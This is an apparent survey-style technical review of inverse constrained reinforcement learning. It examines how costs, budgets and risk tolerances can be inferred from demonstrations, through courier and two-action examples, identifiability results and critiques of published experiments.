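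The courier who splits the days evenly between the school street and the ring road is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Treat each day as one trajectory. At δ = 0.9, neither road may cost more than d, because if one did, the courier would exceed the threshold on half of all days. The alternating procedure therefore stops with the agent free to take the school street every day. At δ = 0.4, it stops with the agent on the school street 60% of the time, and only δ = 0.5 reproduces the courier's even split.

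The proof works under the stronger assumption that the expert's policy is the only optimal one for some candidate cost function at the same d and δ that the algorithm uses. This cost function can replace the constant one, because the expert's policy satisfies its constraint and any other policy that earns as much reward violates it. Here the observer must use the correct δ, whereas the theorem for average costs works with any positive budget and so does not require knowing the demonstrator's tolerance.

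### Smoothing the threshold

In practice, the algorithm estimates P(C ≤ d) from the share of sampled trajectories that stay within d. A tiny change to the cost function usually leaves every trajectory on the same side of the threshold, so the share stays the same and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Gaurav therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a smooth curve,

h(C, d) = ½ − (C − d) / (2√((C − d)² + ε)),

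where ε is again a small positive number. The curve is close to 1 well below the threshold, ½ at the threshold and close to 0 well above it.

Gaurav prefers this curve to the more common logistic one because it flattens more slowly. With ε = 0.01, its slope one unit from the threshold is about 0.005, while a logistic curve that is equally steep at the threshold has a slope of about 0.00000004 there. Trajectories near the threshold still have by far the most influence on the learned costs.

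The policy step also needs a gradient, and the thesis gives one with two terms. The first makes actions more likely if they occur on trajectories within the threshold. The second measures how a trajectory's cost changes with the policy's parameters. But the cost of a fixed trajectory doesn't depend on those parameters, so the first term is the full gradient and the second counts part of the effect twice. The extra term may do little harm if it points in roughly the same direction as the first.

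### Results with a known threshold and level

Gaurav tested the direct method on a gridworld, a version of CartPole and two simulated walking robots, with demonstrators trained under a known cost function. Gaurav compared this method with the indirect method, with its reduced budget, and with a method that limits CVaR from Xu and Liu's *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). All three learners received the demonstrator's d and δ. The table gives averages over five training runs.

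| Task | δ | Cost error, indirect | Cost error, direct | Cost error, CVaR method | Within d, indirect | Within d, direct | Within d, CVaR method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 86% | 72% | 0% |
| CartPole | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 95% | 71% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 85% | 72% | 0% |
| Half-cheetah | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 72% | 61% | 0% |

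The direct method had a lower cost error than the indirect one on three tasks, though only barely on the gridworld. It also came closer to the demonstrator's behavior on all four, but some of this advantage may come from the policy step, since the indirect method used a different training procedure on CartPole and the robots. The indirect method was more cautious than necessary, as Markov's inequality would suggest. On CartPole, 95% of its trajectories stayed within the limit, when only 70% had to.

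Gaurav computes the percentages in the last three columns with the cost function that each method learned, so they show whether an agent obeyed its own learned rule, not whether it would have obeyed the true one. Averaging also obscures unsuccessful runs. On the ant, the direct method averages 72% with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so at least one run must have ended well below 70%.

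The comparison with Xu and Liu is also weak because Gaurav ran their method with value at risk, the cost that a share δ of trajectories does not exceed, although the method was designed for CVaR. Keeping value at risk at or below d is the same as meeting the probability limit, so the choice made the goals comparable. But Gaurav suggests that the mismatch may explain the method's poor results.

### The effect of δ

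The true constraint is unknown for the HighD highway recordings, so Gaurav tried two levels of δ with the same threshold of 0.1. At δ = 0.9, the learned high-cost region did not overlap with the recorded drivers' behavior, much as with a hard constraint, but at δ = 0.5 it did. Depending on δ, the same recordings therefore produced a rule that drivers almost always keep or one that they may break half the time.

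A CartPole experiment with δ set to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 had a similar outcome. As δ rose, the algorithm lowered the cost in several places so that more trajectories would stay within the threshold. The agent's behavior remained similar to the demonstrator's, and Gaurav considers the resulting cost functions valid alternatives. An observer who does not know δ could not choose among them by how well they reproduce the behavior. Gaurav lists the need to set δ in advance as a limitation of the method.

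### Learning a distribution of costs

Xu and Liu also alternate between a policy and a constraint, but their policy step maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus subject to

CVaR_α(C) ≤ b.

CVaR_α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of trajectories. Its definition allows each trajectory's probability to be multiplied by up to 1/α, as long as the total stays at 1, and takes the highest average cost that this can produce. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter gets four times its usual weight and the rest get none. At α = 1, the weights cannot change, so CVaR is the ordinary mean.

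The agent needs the whole distribution of future costs to calculate the probability of violation. A neural network predicts 64 quantiles of the total future cost from each state. After every step, training compares these quantiles with the cost just incurred plus the discounted quantiles of the next state, and adjusts the prediction accordingly. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the same with a single average. In one gridworld with known constraints, an agent trained with quantiles stayed farther from the forbidden cells than an ordinary agent did, so a random slip was less likely to push it into them.

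The constraint step learns a feasibility for every state-action pair and computes the cost from it as in VICRL. The likelihood of a demonstration includes the product of the feasibilities of all its steps, so a single step with a feasibility of zero makes the whole demonstration impossible. Xu and Liu also train two generative models, one on the demonstrations and one on the agent's trajectories, and use them to create more examples of each kind. The added examples help the cost function where the original data are sparse.

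The tests added random noise to gridworlds and simulated robots. In three gridworlds with a 1% chance of a random action, the method violated the true constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of trajectories, compared with 33%, 19% and 45% for the best of four other learners in each case. On the half-cheetah at the highest noise level, its violation rate was 7%, compared with 29% for the next best learner. On the ant, it earned the most reward, but its violation rate of 42% was higher than that of three of the other learners.

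No demonstrator in these experiments has a violation allowance. Xu and Liu set b to 0.00000001 rather than zero because complete avoidance is difficult in a noisy environment. When costs are non-negative, CVaR_α is at most the mean divided by α, so at α = 0.25 it can't exceed four times the mean. With b this close to zero, limiting either the mean or CVaR_α practically prohibits violations. The lower violation rates are therefore better evidence for their method for training cautious agents than for any ability to infer how much risk a demonstrator accepts.

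The choice of α also varies. Xu and Liu report 0.25 for the half-cheetah and the pendulum and 0.95 for the other three robots. If these numbers follow their formula, 0.95 is nearly risk-neutral, and the couriers' CVaR would be 3.05 and 3.11, close to their shared average of 3.

The two methods also assume different kinds of demonstrators. Gaurav assumes someone who maximizes reward while exceeding the threshold at most a known share of the time, and who does not care by how much. Xu and Liu argue that human experts are often risk-averse and give up reward to avoid bad outcomes. One could tell these demonstrators apart by making the worst violations ten times as severe without changing how often they occur. The risk-averse demonstrator would become more careful, but the other would have no reason to change.

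### What the demonstrations must contain

An observer can sometimes infer a demonstrator's risk tolerance from the risks they chose to take, without seeing any violations. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, limit the probability that the next step leads to a dangerous state. They estimate this limit as the highest such probability among the demonstrated actions, raised if necessary so that every state has a permitted action. If a hiker takes a path with a 10% chance of slipping into a ditch, but never a shorter one with a 40% chance, the estimate is 10%, even if the hiker never slips.

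An observer can estimate the risk limit only if they know the transition probabilities, and a single careless choice by the demonstrator can raise the estimate. The limit also applies to each step separately, so twenty steps with a 10% risk each have an 88% chance of at least one violation. McPherson and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations, and the first five constraints it inferred were correct. But they fixed the limit at 25% for every state, so the experiment did not test how well the algorithm estimates an unknown limit.

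Without known transition probabilities, δ has to be estimated from how often violations occur, so the data must include some. Many methods assume there are none. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) treats the demonstrated state-action pairs as known to be safe, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* requires the constraint to hold at every time step. If a demonstrator did violate the constraint, such a method would take this as evidence that the behavior was allowed.

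The demonstrations also have to be complete trajectories, because a fragment may not reveal whether the total cost exceeded d. The observer needs some way to recognize violations, such as a known cost function and threshold, or labels from a person. The demonstrator must also have had something to gain from further violations, because otherwise a violation rate of 5% shows only that the demonstrator tolerates at least 5%.

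Showing that a violation rate is low takes many trajectories. If a demonstrator exceeds the threshold on 5% of trajectories, a sample of 50 independent trajectories has an 8% chance of containing no violations. It takes 59 trajectories without a violation to reject a rate of 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, and 299 to reject a rate of 1%.

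## When the budget and the scale of the cost can be told apart

Scaling a cost function and its budget by the same positive factor doesn't change behavior, so an inferred budget of 0.5 means nothing until something else fixes the unit of cost. Some other changes to the cost also leave behavior the same. One environment can still reveal a lot about the cost function if the constraint is active and the observer knows the reward and how random the demonstrator is.

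### Changes that leave behavior the same

Take any number k above zero. For every occupancy measure μ,

Σ μ(s, a) · kc(s, a) ≤ kb exactly when Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b,

because dividing both sides of the first inequality by k gives the second. The pairs (c, b) and (kc, kb) therefore allow exactly the same policies. The argument makes no use of the reward, the transition probabilities, the starting distribution or the discount factor, so it holds in every environment, and no new task can separate the two pairs. The price absorbs the difference. It falls from λ to λ/k, while the products λc and λb stay the same.

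Only the ratio of the budget to the costs matters. In the courier example, a cost of 1 for the school street with a budget of 0.5 is the same rule as a cost of 10 with a budget of 5, since both allow the school street on half of all days. A limit on the probability of violation also stays the same when its threshold d is rescaled with the costs, but its level δ is a pure number and does not depend on their scale.

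Adding a constant m to every cost is also harmless if the budget rises to match. The shares in an occupancy measure add up to 1, so every policy's average cost rises by m, and (c + m, b + m) allows the same policies as (c, b). If the budget is on the discounted total, it must rise by m/(1 − γ). *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of inverse methods for route and activity choice, notes that adding a constant to rewards is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled, and the same condition applies to costs.

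This shift can make a hard constraint look soft. Costs of 1 for permitted actions and 2 for forbidden ones, with a budget of 1, rule out the same actions as costs of 0 and 1 with a budget of 0. A budget above zero indicates tolerance for violations only if permitted behavior has zero cost.

The third change is potential shaping. Choose any function η of the state, called a potential, and let ν₀ be the distribution of starting states. The new cost and budget are

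c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + η(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) η(s′),

b′ = b + (1 − γ) Σ ν₀(s) η(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential η is 10 in a restricted zone and zero elsewhere. The potential subtracts 9 from the cost of the step that enters the zone and adds 10 to the cost of the next step, taken inside the zone. Discounting by one step reduces that 10 to 9, so the two changes cancel. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except η(s₀), the potential of the starting state, because no earlier step subtracted it. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's total cost shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant m to the cost of every step is the special case in which η equals m/(1 − γ) everywhere.

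Unlike scaling, shaping depends on the environment, because its formula contains the transition probabilities. If a road closes or a robot gets a new motor, two cost functions that were equivalent under shaping may forbid different policies.

### Slack constraints

If the constraint is slack, the demonstrator follows the policy that would be best with no limit. That policy is also the best in any set of policies that contains it. Any cost function therefore explains the demonstrator's behavior, as long as the budget is at least the demonstrator's average cost under that function.

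In the two-action example, a demonstrator's taking the second action 88% of the time is consistent with a cost of 1 on that action and any budget of 0.88 or more. It is also consistent with a cost of 1 on the first action and any budget of 0.12 or more, so the observer can't even tell which action is costly.

When the cost function is known, demonstrations give a lower bound on the budget even if the constraint is slack. If a company's drivers average six hours a day at the wheel, the limit is at least six hours, but it could be eight or twelve.

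An observer who knows the reward and the temperature can check for this case by computing the unconstrained policy and comparing it with the demonstrations. If the demonstrator is at 75% instead of 88%, the constraint, if there is one, must be active.

### Theorem 4.5: unknown rewards under known costs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask which rewards could have produced a demonstrator's behavior when the costs and budgets are known. Their Theorem 4.5 assumes Slater's condition, and a convex regularizer f that the agent subtracts from its reward. An occupancy measure μ that stays within the budgets is then optimal for a reward r exactly when

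r = g + u + Σ λᵢcᵢ − e.

Here g is a subgradient of f at μ, and u is a shaping term, η(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) η(s′), for some potential η. The sum over i covers the active constraints, each with a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. The last term, e, is nonnegative and can be positive only at state-action pairs that the demonstrator never uses.

The proof makes the constrained problem unconstrained by setting the regularizer f to infinity outside the allowed set. At the optimum, the reward must then be a subgradient of this extended regularizer. Slater's condition lets the subgradient split into a part from f and a part from the boundary of the allowed set, u + Σ λᵢcᵢ − e. Each term in the boundary part describes a way to alter the reward without giving the agent a reason to change its behavior. For example, the reward can be raised for something the agent already does as much as it is allowed to, or lowered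 for something it never does.

With the entropy bonus, g(s, a) is T ln π(a|s), where T is the temperature. The term e disappears because the agent takes every action with positive probability. If there are also no cost constraints, then r = T ln π + u. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this case directly in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For any policy with positive probabilities and any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that makes the policy optimal and v its value function.

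Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. A seven-by-seven gridworld with eight actions has 392 rewards. The action probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so a policy supplies seven independent numbers per cell, or 343 in all. That leaves 49 numbers undetermined, which are the values of v, one per cell. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also change freely on sets of state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits with probability zero.

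An active constraint adds λc to the formula, which makes rewards harder to identify. In the two-action example, the budget limits the demonstrator to taking the second action 75% of the time. Any reward function that gives the second action at least ln 3 (about 1.10) more than the first produces this behavior. The true difference is 2, but a difference of 50 would produce the same behavior. An observer who knows the budget therefore learns only a lower bound on how much the demonstrator prefers the second action.

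### Reversing the roles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not treat the case of a known reward and an unknown cost, but a derivation from their condition takes only a rearrangement. With one active constraint, a known temperature and the demonstrator's policy π_E, the condition becomes

λc(s, a) = r(s, a) − T ln π_E(a|s) − v(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The observer knows r and T, and with unlimited data also π_E and P. The unknowns on the right are the values v(s), and different choices of v change the result only by shaping. The left side is therefore fixed up to shaping. If λ is above zero, dividing by it gives c up to shaping and a positive factor. An active constraint holds with equality, so the budget is the demonstrator's own average cost:

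b = Σ μ_E(s, a) c(s, a).

Conversely, every cost function in this family explains the behavior if b is the demonstrator's average cost under it. For any v and any λ above zero, the formula gives a c for which π_E is the best policy of an unconstrained agent with reward r − λc. Any policy within the budget has a Lagrangian at least as high as its own regularized reward. The demonstrator's policy has the highest Lagrangian, which equals its regularized reward because its average cost is exactly b. No policy within the budget can therefore have a higher regularized reward.

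To see what the formula recovers, suppose the courier now has a temperature of 1 and the same rewards as before: 2 for the school street, 1 for the ring road and 0 for the back road. Without a rule, the courier would take the school street on 67% of days. The rule limits this to 50%, and on the other days the courier takes the ring road e (about 2.7) times as often as the back road.

| Route | Reward | Share of days | Reward − ln(share) | After subtracting 2.01 | After dividing by 0.69 |
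|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School street | 2 | 50.0% | 2.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Ring road | 1 | 36.6% | 2.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Back road | 0 | 13.4% | 2.01 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column is already a valid cost function, with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost and a budget of 2.35. Subtracting a constant and rescaling gives costs of 1, 0 and 0 and a budget of 0.5, which together match the courier's actual rule. The penalty for each additional day on the school street is then 0.69 units of reward.

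In the earlier version of this example, the courier had no entropy bonus and never took the back road, so nothing determined that road's cost. Here the courier takes it on 13.4% of days, and that frequency shows it costs the same as the ring road. Estimates are worst for rare actions. Seeing an action twice in 1,000 choices instead of once lowers its inferred penalty by T ln 2, or about 0.69 at a temperature of 1.

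The budget of 2.35 is the courier's average reward plus the entropy bonus, so this version of the rule forbids doing any better than the courier did. It is the entropy-regularized counterpart of the cost proportional to reward in Gaurav and colleagues' proof. Like that proof, the formula works even for behavior that had nothing to do with a constraint. Without further restrictions on the cost, a good fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator had a budget. Requiring non-negative costs doesn't help when episodes have a fixed length or never end, because adding a large enough constant to every cost always meets that requirement.

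Restricting the form of the cost can remove the freedom to shape it. Suppose the observer knows that one action in each state, such as braking, has zero cost. Setting c to zero for that action gives one equation per state. Because γ is below 1, these equations determine v uniquely, which leaves only the scale of the cost undetermined.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition for rewards that depend only on the state, and it also applies to costs such as those on forbidden cells. If only constant potentials have a shaping term that is the same for every action, λc is fixed up to a constant. A short list of known features can also be enough to fix λc, provided that no combination of them is a shaping term. A list with one feature for every state fails this test, because the features add up to a constant, which is a shaping term.

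Inference is harder with several budgets, because the formula then gives only the sum of the costs weighted by their multipliers, Σ λᵢcᵢ. If a driver has one limit on speeding and another on fuel, a single combined cost with a single budget explains the behavior in that environment equally well.

### Unknown temperature, or no entropy bonus

When the reward is unknown, not knowing the temperature matters little, because r = T ln π + u and doubling T only doubles the inferred reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* likewise notes that rescaling a reward can be equivalent to rescaling the noise in the choices. When the reward is known and the cost is inferred, the reward's scale is already fixed. A different temperature then changes T ln π_E but not r, so the inferred cost function changes in shape as well as size.

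The table shows what different observers would infer from the same courier, with the lowest cost set to 0 and the highest to 1.

| Assumed temperature | School street | Ring road | Back road | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |

An observer who assumes a temperature of 2 concludes that the courier's rule is mainly about the back road. At that temperature, the courier should use the back road on more than 13.4% of days, so something appears to be keeping the courier off it. All three rows reproduce the courier's choices exactly.

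Knowing that each cost is either 0 or 1 rules out some possibilities but still leaves more than one. At a temperature of about 1.52, the school street and the back road both cost 1 and the budget is 0.63. At about 3.19, only the back road costs 1 and the budget is 0.13. The observer needs independent evidence about the temperature, such as choices the same person made where no constraint could apply.

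A demonstrator with no entropy bonus reveals much less. Cao and colleagues note that very little can be said about the reward of such an agent, since a constant reward makes every action optimal. For costs, the formula again includes the term e from Theorem 4.5, so it gives λc, up to shaping, only for the state-action pairs the demonstrator uses, and a lower bound for the rest. For the original courier, who split the days evenly between the school street and the ring road, if we set the cost of the school street to 1 and the ring road to 0, the back road can have any cost from −1 upward.

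Larger problems have the same difficulty. With n states and one active constraint, the linear program always has an optimal policy that uses at most n + 1 state-action pairs. A demonstrator who follows it supplies at most n + 1 equations, but there are already n + 1 unknowns in the potential's n free values and the scale. This leaves only the inequalities to constrain the cost function.

Other regularizers fall in between. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example that replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty on the squared size of the probabilities. The agent always takes the second action, so the observer can't determine the exact cost of the first. When a regularizer allows probabilities of zero, an unused action gives only a lower bound on its cost.

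### Choosing a unit of cost

Physical units are the best solution where they exist. If the cost is fuel in liters or time above the speed limit in seconds, the observer can measure it and does not have to choose a scale. The budget is then an average of measurements, such as 40 seconds of speeding per trip. Because the cost function is known beforehand, inferring the constraint only requires checking that it is active and computing the demonstrator's average.

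Another convention is to give every state-action pair a cost of 0 or 1. A budget per step is then the share of time the demonstrator may spend on the unwanted behavior, and a budget on the undiscounted total is the number of steps they may spend on it. Such budgets are easy to understand, but a scratched fender and a collision get the same cost.

A third option is to fix the cost's norm, a measure of its overall size. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) does this for linear control systems with quadratic costs. It requires the diagonal entries of the matrix that penalizes control effort to sum to the number of control inputs. It also ties the cost of the final state to the cost along the trajectory, which restricts potential shaping.

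A norm gives a unique answer, but the resulting budget depends on what else is in the model. Suppose the norm sets the highest cost to 1, and the courier's budget is 0.5. Adding a fourth route ten times as bad as the school street reduces the school street's cost to 0.1 and the budget to 0.05, although the rule for the first three routes is the same. Budgets under a norm are comparable only between models with the same states and actions.

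The same budget can be stricter in one task than in another, even when both tasks measure cost in the same unit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) explains that researchers typically choose cost thresholds separately for each task, to keep them from being too loose or too tight. It also tested a threshold of 20 on six simulated robot tasks. On two of them, in which a robot pushes a box or presses buttons, returns fell to nearly zero for every method, including an agent trained with the true cost. On a third, in which a robot has to reach a goal, that agent earned a return of 23.5. The multiplier λ is a better measure than the budget of how much a limit holds an agent back.

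A penalty model does not have this problem with scale, because the formula gives the penalty itself, in units of reward and up to shaping. For the courier, a penalty of 0.69 on the school street reproduces the 50% share, while doubling it would cut the share to 33%. Nothing else in the penalty model could offset that doubling, whereas in the budget model halving the price would offset a doubled cost. The penalty model's scale is therefore identified only because the model assumes there is no budget, and the data from one environment fit both models equally well.

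### Fixing the budget in advance

Gaurav and colleagues write that fixing the budget loses no generality, provided, as a footnote adds, that the learned cost function can take arbitrary values. Their own cost function cannot, because its network ends in a sigmoid, which keeps every output between 0 and 1. Multiplying the costs and the budget by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged, so the observer can freely choose either the budget or the highest cost, but this setup restricts both.

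In the courier example, a cost of 0.5 for the school street gives the right rule if the budget is fixed at 0.25. If the budget is fixed at 0.75, the cost would have to be 1.5, which the network can't produce.

Adding a constant to the costs solves this problem. Costs of 1 for the school street and 0.5 for the other two roads, with a budget of 0.75, again allow the school street on half of all days. When all episodes have the same length, a similar adjustment works for any fixed budget between zero and the highest possible total cost. In that case, the claim that no generality is lost still holds, but for a different reason than the footnote gives.

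With this solution, the cost function looks wrong and is harder to learn. For a budget of 0.95, the costs could be 1 for the school street and 0.9 for each of the two harmless roads. If the network outputs 0.91 instead of 0.9 for the harmless roads, the permitted share of the school street falls from 50% to 44%. With costs of 1, 0 and 0 and a budget of 0.5, the same error of 0.01 would lower it only to 49.5%.

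Gaurav and colleagues tested the effect of the budget in the two gridworlds by running the method with budgets of 2.99 and 5.99, five times each, in addition to the 0.99 used for their main results. They expected a larger budget to produce a larger error in the cost function and more state-action pairs with high costs, and they report that plots of the learned costs show both effects. Gaurav repeats the plots and the conclusion in the thesis. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives error figures for the two larger budgets.

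This outcome suggests that the budget is more than a choice of unit, since otherwise tripling it would triple the costs without changing the pattern of costly cells. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the spread to the looser limit, which lets the agent visit more costly states. A more specific reason may be that the sigmoid keeps the cost of each step below 1. These gridworlds have no discounting, so a route can exceed a budget of 0.99 in one step but needs at least three steps to exceed 2.99 and six to exceed 5.99. To rule out a shortcut that crosses only one or two forbidden cells under the larger budgets, the method has to raise the cost of harmless cells along the way.

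It is unclear from the description of these runs whether they all used the same demonstrations. If the demonstrators also received the larger budgets, they were following a different rule in each run, and the runs would not test the footnote's claim.

The budgets in the main experiments vary widely. The table compares each budget with the highest total cost the sigmoid allows, given the discount factor and the maximum episode length.

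| Task | Budget | How they chose it | Highest possible total | Budget as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds A and B | 0.99 | To exclude any costly cell | 50 | 2% |
| CartPole (move right) | 50 | Search over 30 and 50 | 87 | 58% |
| CartPole (middle) | 30 | Search over 30 and 50 | 87 | 35% |
| Ant | 5 | Search over 5 and 15 | 99 | 5% |
| Half-cheetah | 15 | Search over 5 and 15 | 100 | 15% |
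| ExiD | 5 | Search over 5 and 15 | 100 | 5% |
| HighD | 0.1 | Preset | 100 | 0.1% |

Searching for a budget would be pointless if its value made no difference. On the simulated tasks the search is partly justified, because the same budget also applied to the demonstrators. Gaurav and colleagues generated demonstrations whose average true cost stayed within it, and a cart that starts in a costly position needs a large budget. The ExiD data are recordings of real drivers, so there the search could only have tuned the learner. The appendix gives no criterion for choosing between the candidate budgets.

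Sharing the budget also makes the simulated results look better than an observer could expect in practice. The learner received the budget that the demonstrators had obeyed, the true costs were 0 or 1, and the network's outputs lay in the same range, so the scale was right from the start. The low errors in the cost function show that the method can find which states are costly once it is given the scale.

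Gaurav and colleagues defend the sigmoid with a separate test, in which they trained networks of several sizes directly on the true cost functions. The size they use reached an error of 0.00 on all six simulated tasks, while a network with one hidden layer had errors of up to 0.09. The test confirms that the network can represent costs of 0 and 1, but not that it can represent the larger costs that a larger fixed budget would require.

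A simple alternative is to keep the costs between 0 and 1 and estimate the budget from the data. Kim and colleagues' method does something close to this by setting the agent's limit to the expert's average cost under the current cost function. That average equals the budget when the constraint is active.

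## Telling a budget from a fixed penalty by using several tasks

A budget and a fixed penalty that produce the same behavior in one task usually produce different behavior when the rewards change. An observer can use this difference to choose between the two models by watching the same demonstrator in a second task with the same costs but different rewards. The difference also matters in a dispute among researchers, some of whom argue that a method can learn a penalty and leave out the budget, while others find that agents trained this way become unsafe in new tasks.

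### The two-action example with other rewards

In the two-action example, the second action has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the demonstrator takes it 75% of the time. At a temperature of 1, this behavior fits either a budget of 0.75 or a fixed penalty of 0.90. Let the reward for the second action be r instead, with everything else the same.

Under the fixed penalty, the odds of the second action are e^(r − 0.90). They are 3 when r is 2, and every further unit of reward multiplies them by e. Under the budget, the odds are e^r, as they would be with no limit, until the probability of the second action reaches 75%, where it stays.

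| Reward for the second action | Use with no limit | Use under the budget | Price under the budget | Use under the fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 29% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0 | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 0.90 | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 1.90 | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 2.90 | 96% |

If the reward falls to 1, the budget model predicts 73% and the penalty model 52%. The constraint is slack at this reward, so an agent with a budget acts as if it had no limit, but an agent with a fixed penalty still loses 0.90 per violation. If the reward rises to 3, the budget model predicts 75% and the penalty model 89%.

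Under a budget, the penalty per unit of cost adjusts to keep the average cost within the limit. While the constraint is active, this penalty is r − ln 3, so it rises by one unit for every extra unit of reward and cancels the added incentive to incur cost. A fixed penalty doesn't adjust, so the average cost changes with the reward.

A moderate number of choices can distinguish a budget from a fixed penalty if the reward changes enough between tasks. If the observer records 100 choices at a reward of 3 and 75 of them are costly, these choices are about 2,400 times as likely under the budget as under the penalty. With 20 choices, 15 of them costly, the factor is only about 5. At a reward of 2.1, the penalty model predicts that 77% of choices will be costly, and it would typically take more than 3,000 choices to favor the budget by a factor of 20.

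The observer can run this test without knowing the temperature. Suppose the demonstrator takes the second action 75% of the time whether the reward is 2 or 3. A penalty model with a different temperature can match the 75% at a reward of 2, but if the penalty is not negative, the model then predicts at least 84% at a reward of 3.

The test assumes that each task has its own budget. If one budget covers all the tasks together, it acts as a single penalty across all of them, just as a per-task budget acts as a single penalty across all the states within its task. Suppose the second action's reward is 1 on half of all days and 3 on the other half, and the demonstrator may take it on up to 75% of days overall. The budget then acts as a penalty of 0.65, and the demonstrator takes the action on 59% of the low-reward days and 91% of the high-reward days, the same as under a fixed penalty of 0.65.

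To separate these models, the observer has to change the mix of days. If four days in five offer a reward of 3, the shared budget raises the effective penalty to 1.37, and the two shares fall to 41% and 84%. A fixed penalty would keep them at 59% and 91%. The observer therefore needs to know the period over which the demonstrator adds up violations.

### Folding the price into the cost

Kim and colleagues describe constraint inference as a game over a cost function, a price and a policy:

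max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

The policy player tries to outscore the expert by as much as possible. The other two choices try to keep that lead small.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that c and λ appear only as the product λc. If the class of candidate cost functions contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members, then λc is itself a candidate, and a separate search over λ adds nothing. The game becomes

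max over c, min over π of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

Setting λ to 1 in the first game gives the second, so the first game's value is at least as high. Every product λc in the first game is also an allowed cost function in the second, so the first game's value is no higher. A further result is that, when cost functions are weighted sums of fixed features, an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm solves the original problem under some conditions on the policies.

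The condition on the cost class excludes networks whose output stays between 0 and 1, which many earlier methods use. In the two-action example, such a network could produce the penalty of 0.90 that fits a reward of 2, but not the 1.90 that fits a reward of 3. But Kim and colleagues' guarantee requires a bounded class. Hugessen and colleagues reply that this guarantee often doesn't apply to deep networks.

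Their first implementation clips costs to the range 0 to 20, which technically breaks the condition. The second removes the upper limit and adds a term that penalizes the squared cost of the expert's trajectories. They justify this term by assuming that the expert never violates the constraint, which makes the term a poor fit for soft constraints. In the two-action example, with their weight of 0.1, the learned penalty would settle at about 0.48 instead of 0.90, and the agent would take the second action 82% of the time.

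Hugessen and colleagues tested both versions on the five simulated robots of the constraint inference benchmark, with five training runs each. They compared the results with those of the benchmark's maximum entropy learner, which adjusts a separate multiplier. The simple version had fewer violations by most summary statistics. The full version, which also estimates reward and cost separately and periodically resets part of the policy network, earned significantly more reward as well.

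These results show that these robots can perform well without a separate multiplier. They are weaker evidence that removing the multiplier causes the improvement, because the new method also uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The multiplier-based learner did badly when Hugessen and colleagues tried it with that algorithm. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

The experiments do not test whether a budget matters. The true constraints are mostly bans on certain positions, and the agents are tested only on the task in which they learned. In one test on the half-cheetah, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations, and both the full version and the multiplier-based learner ended with almost no violations. That is a good result if the violations were mistakes, but an agent that copied a demonstrator's tolerance would have kept violating the constraint.

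Hugessen and colleagues suggest using the learned function as the cost in a CMDP for the new task and finding a new multiplier, rather than carrying the penalty over unchanged. They conclude that nothing is lost in transfer. This works for a hard constraint, where the limit is zero. For a soft constraint, the new multiplier depends on a budget, which the simplified game does not return.

If the constraint was active in the first task, the observer can recover that budget with one more calculation. In the two-action example, the second action has a learned cost of 0.90 and the demonstrator takes it 75% of the time, so the budget is their product, about 0.68 in these units. At a reward of 3, an agent with this budget needs a multiplier of about 2.1, which raises the penalty on the second action to 1.90 and keeps its frequency at 75%. At a reward of 1, the multiplier drops to zero and the agent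 takes the action 73% of the time. The observer therefore needs the budget to transfer the constraint to new rewards, even though it can learn the cost without a separate multiplier.

### Carrying a penalty into a new environment

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares how many samples an observer needs to learn each of two functions, and how well each transfers. One is a reward correction, which makes the expert's policy optimal when added to the known reward. The other is an explicit cost function for a CMDP.

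Yue and colleagues assume that the learner can query any state and action, and that each query returns a random next state and one of the expert's choices. They derive an upper bound on the number of queries for each approach. The bound for inferring a cost function is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, apart from constants that depend on the problem. This factor is about 11 at γ = 0.7, the value in their gridworlds, and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. They attribute the difference to the fact that a learner inferring a cost function must also estimate which unused actions would have earned more than the expert's, since only those must violate the constraint.

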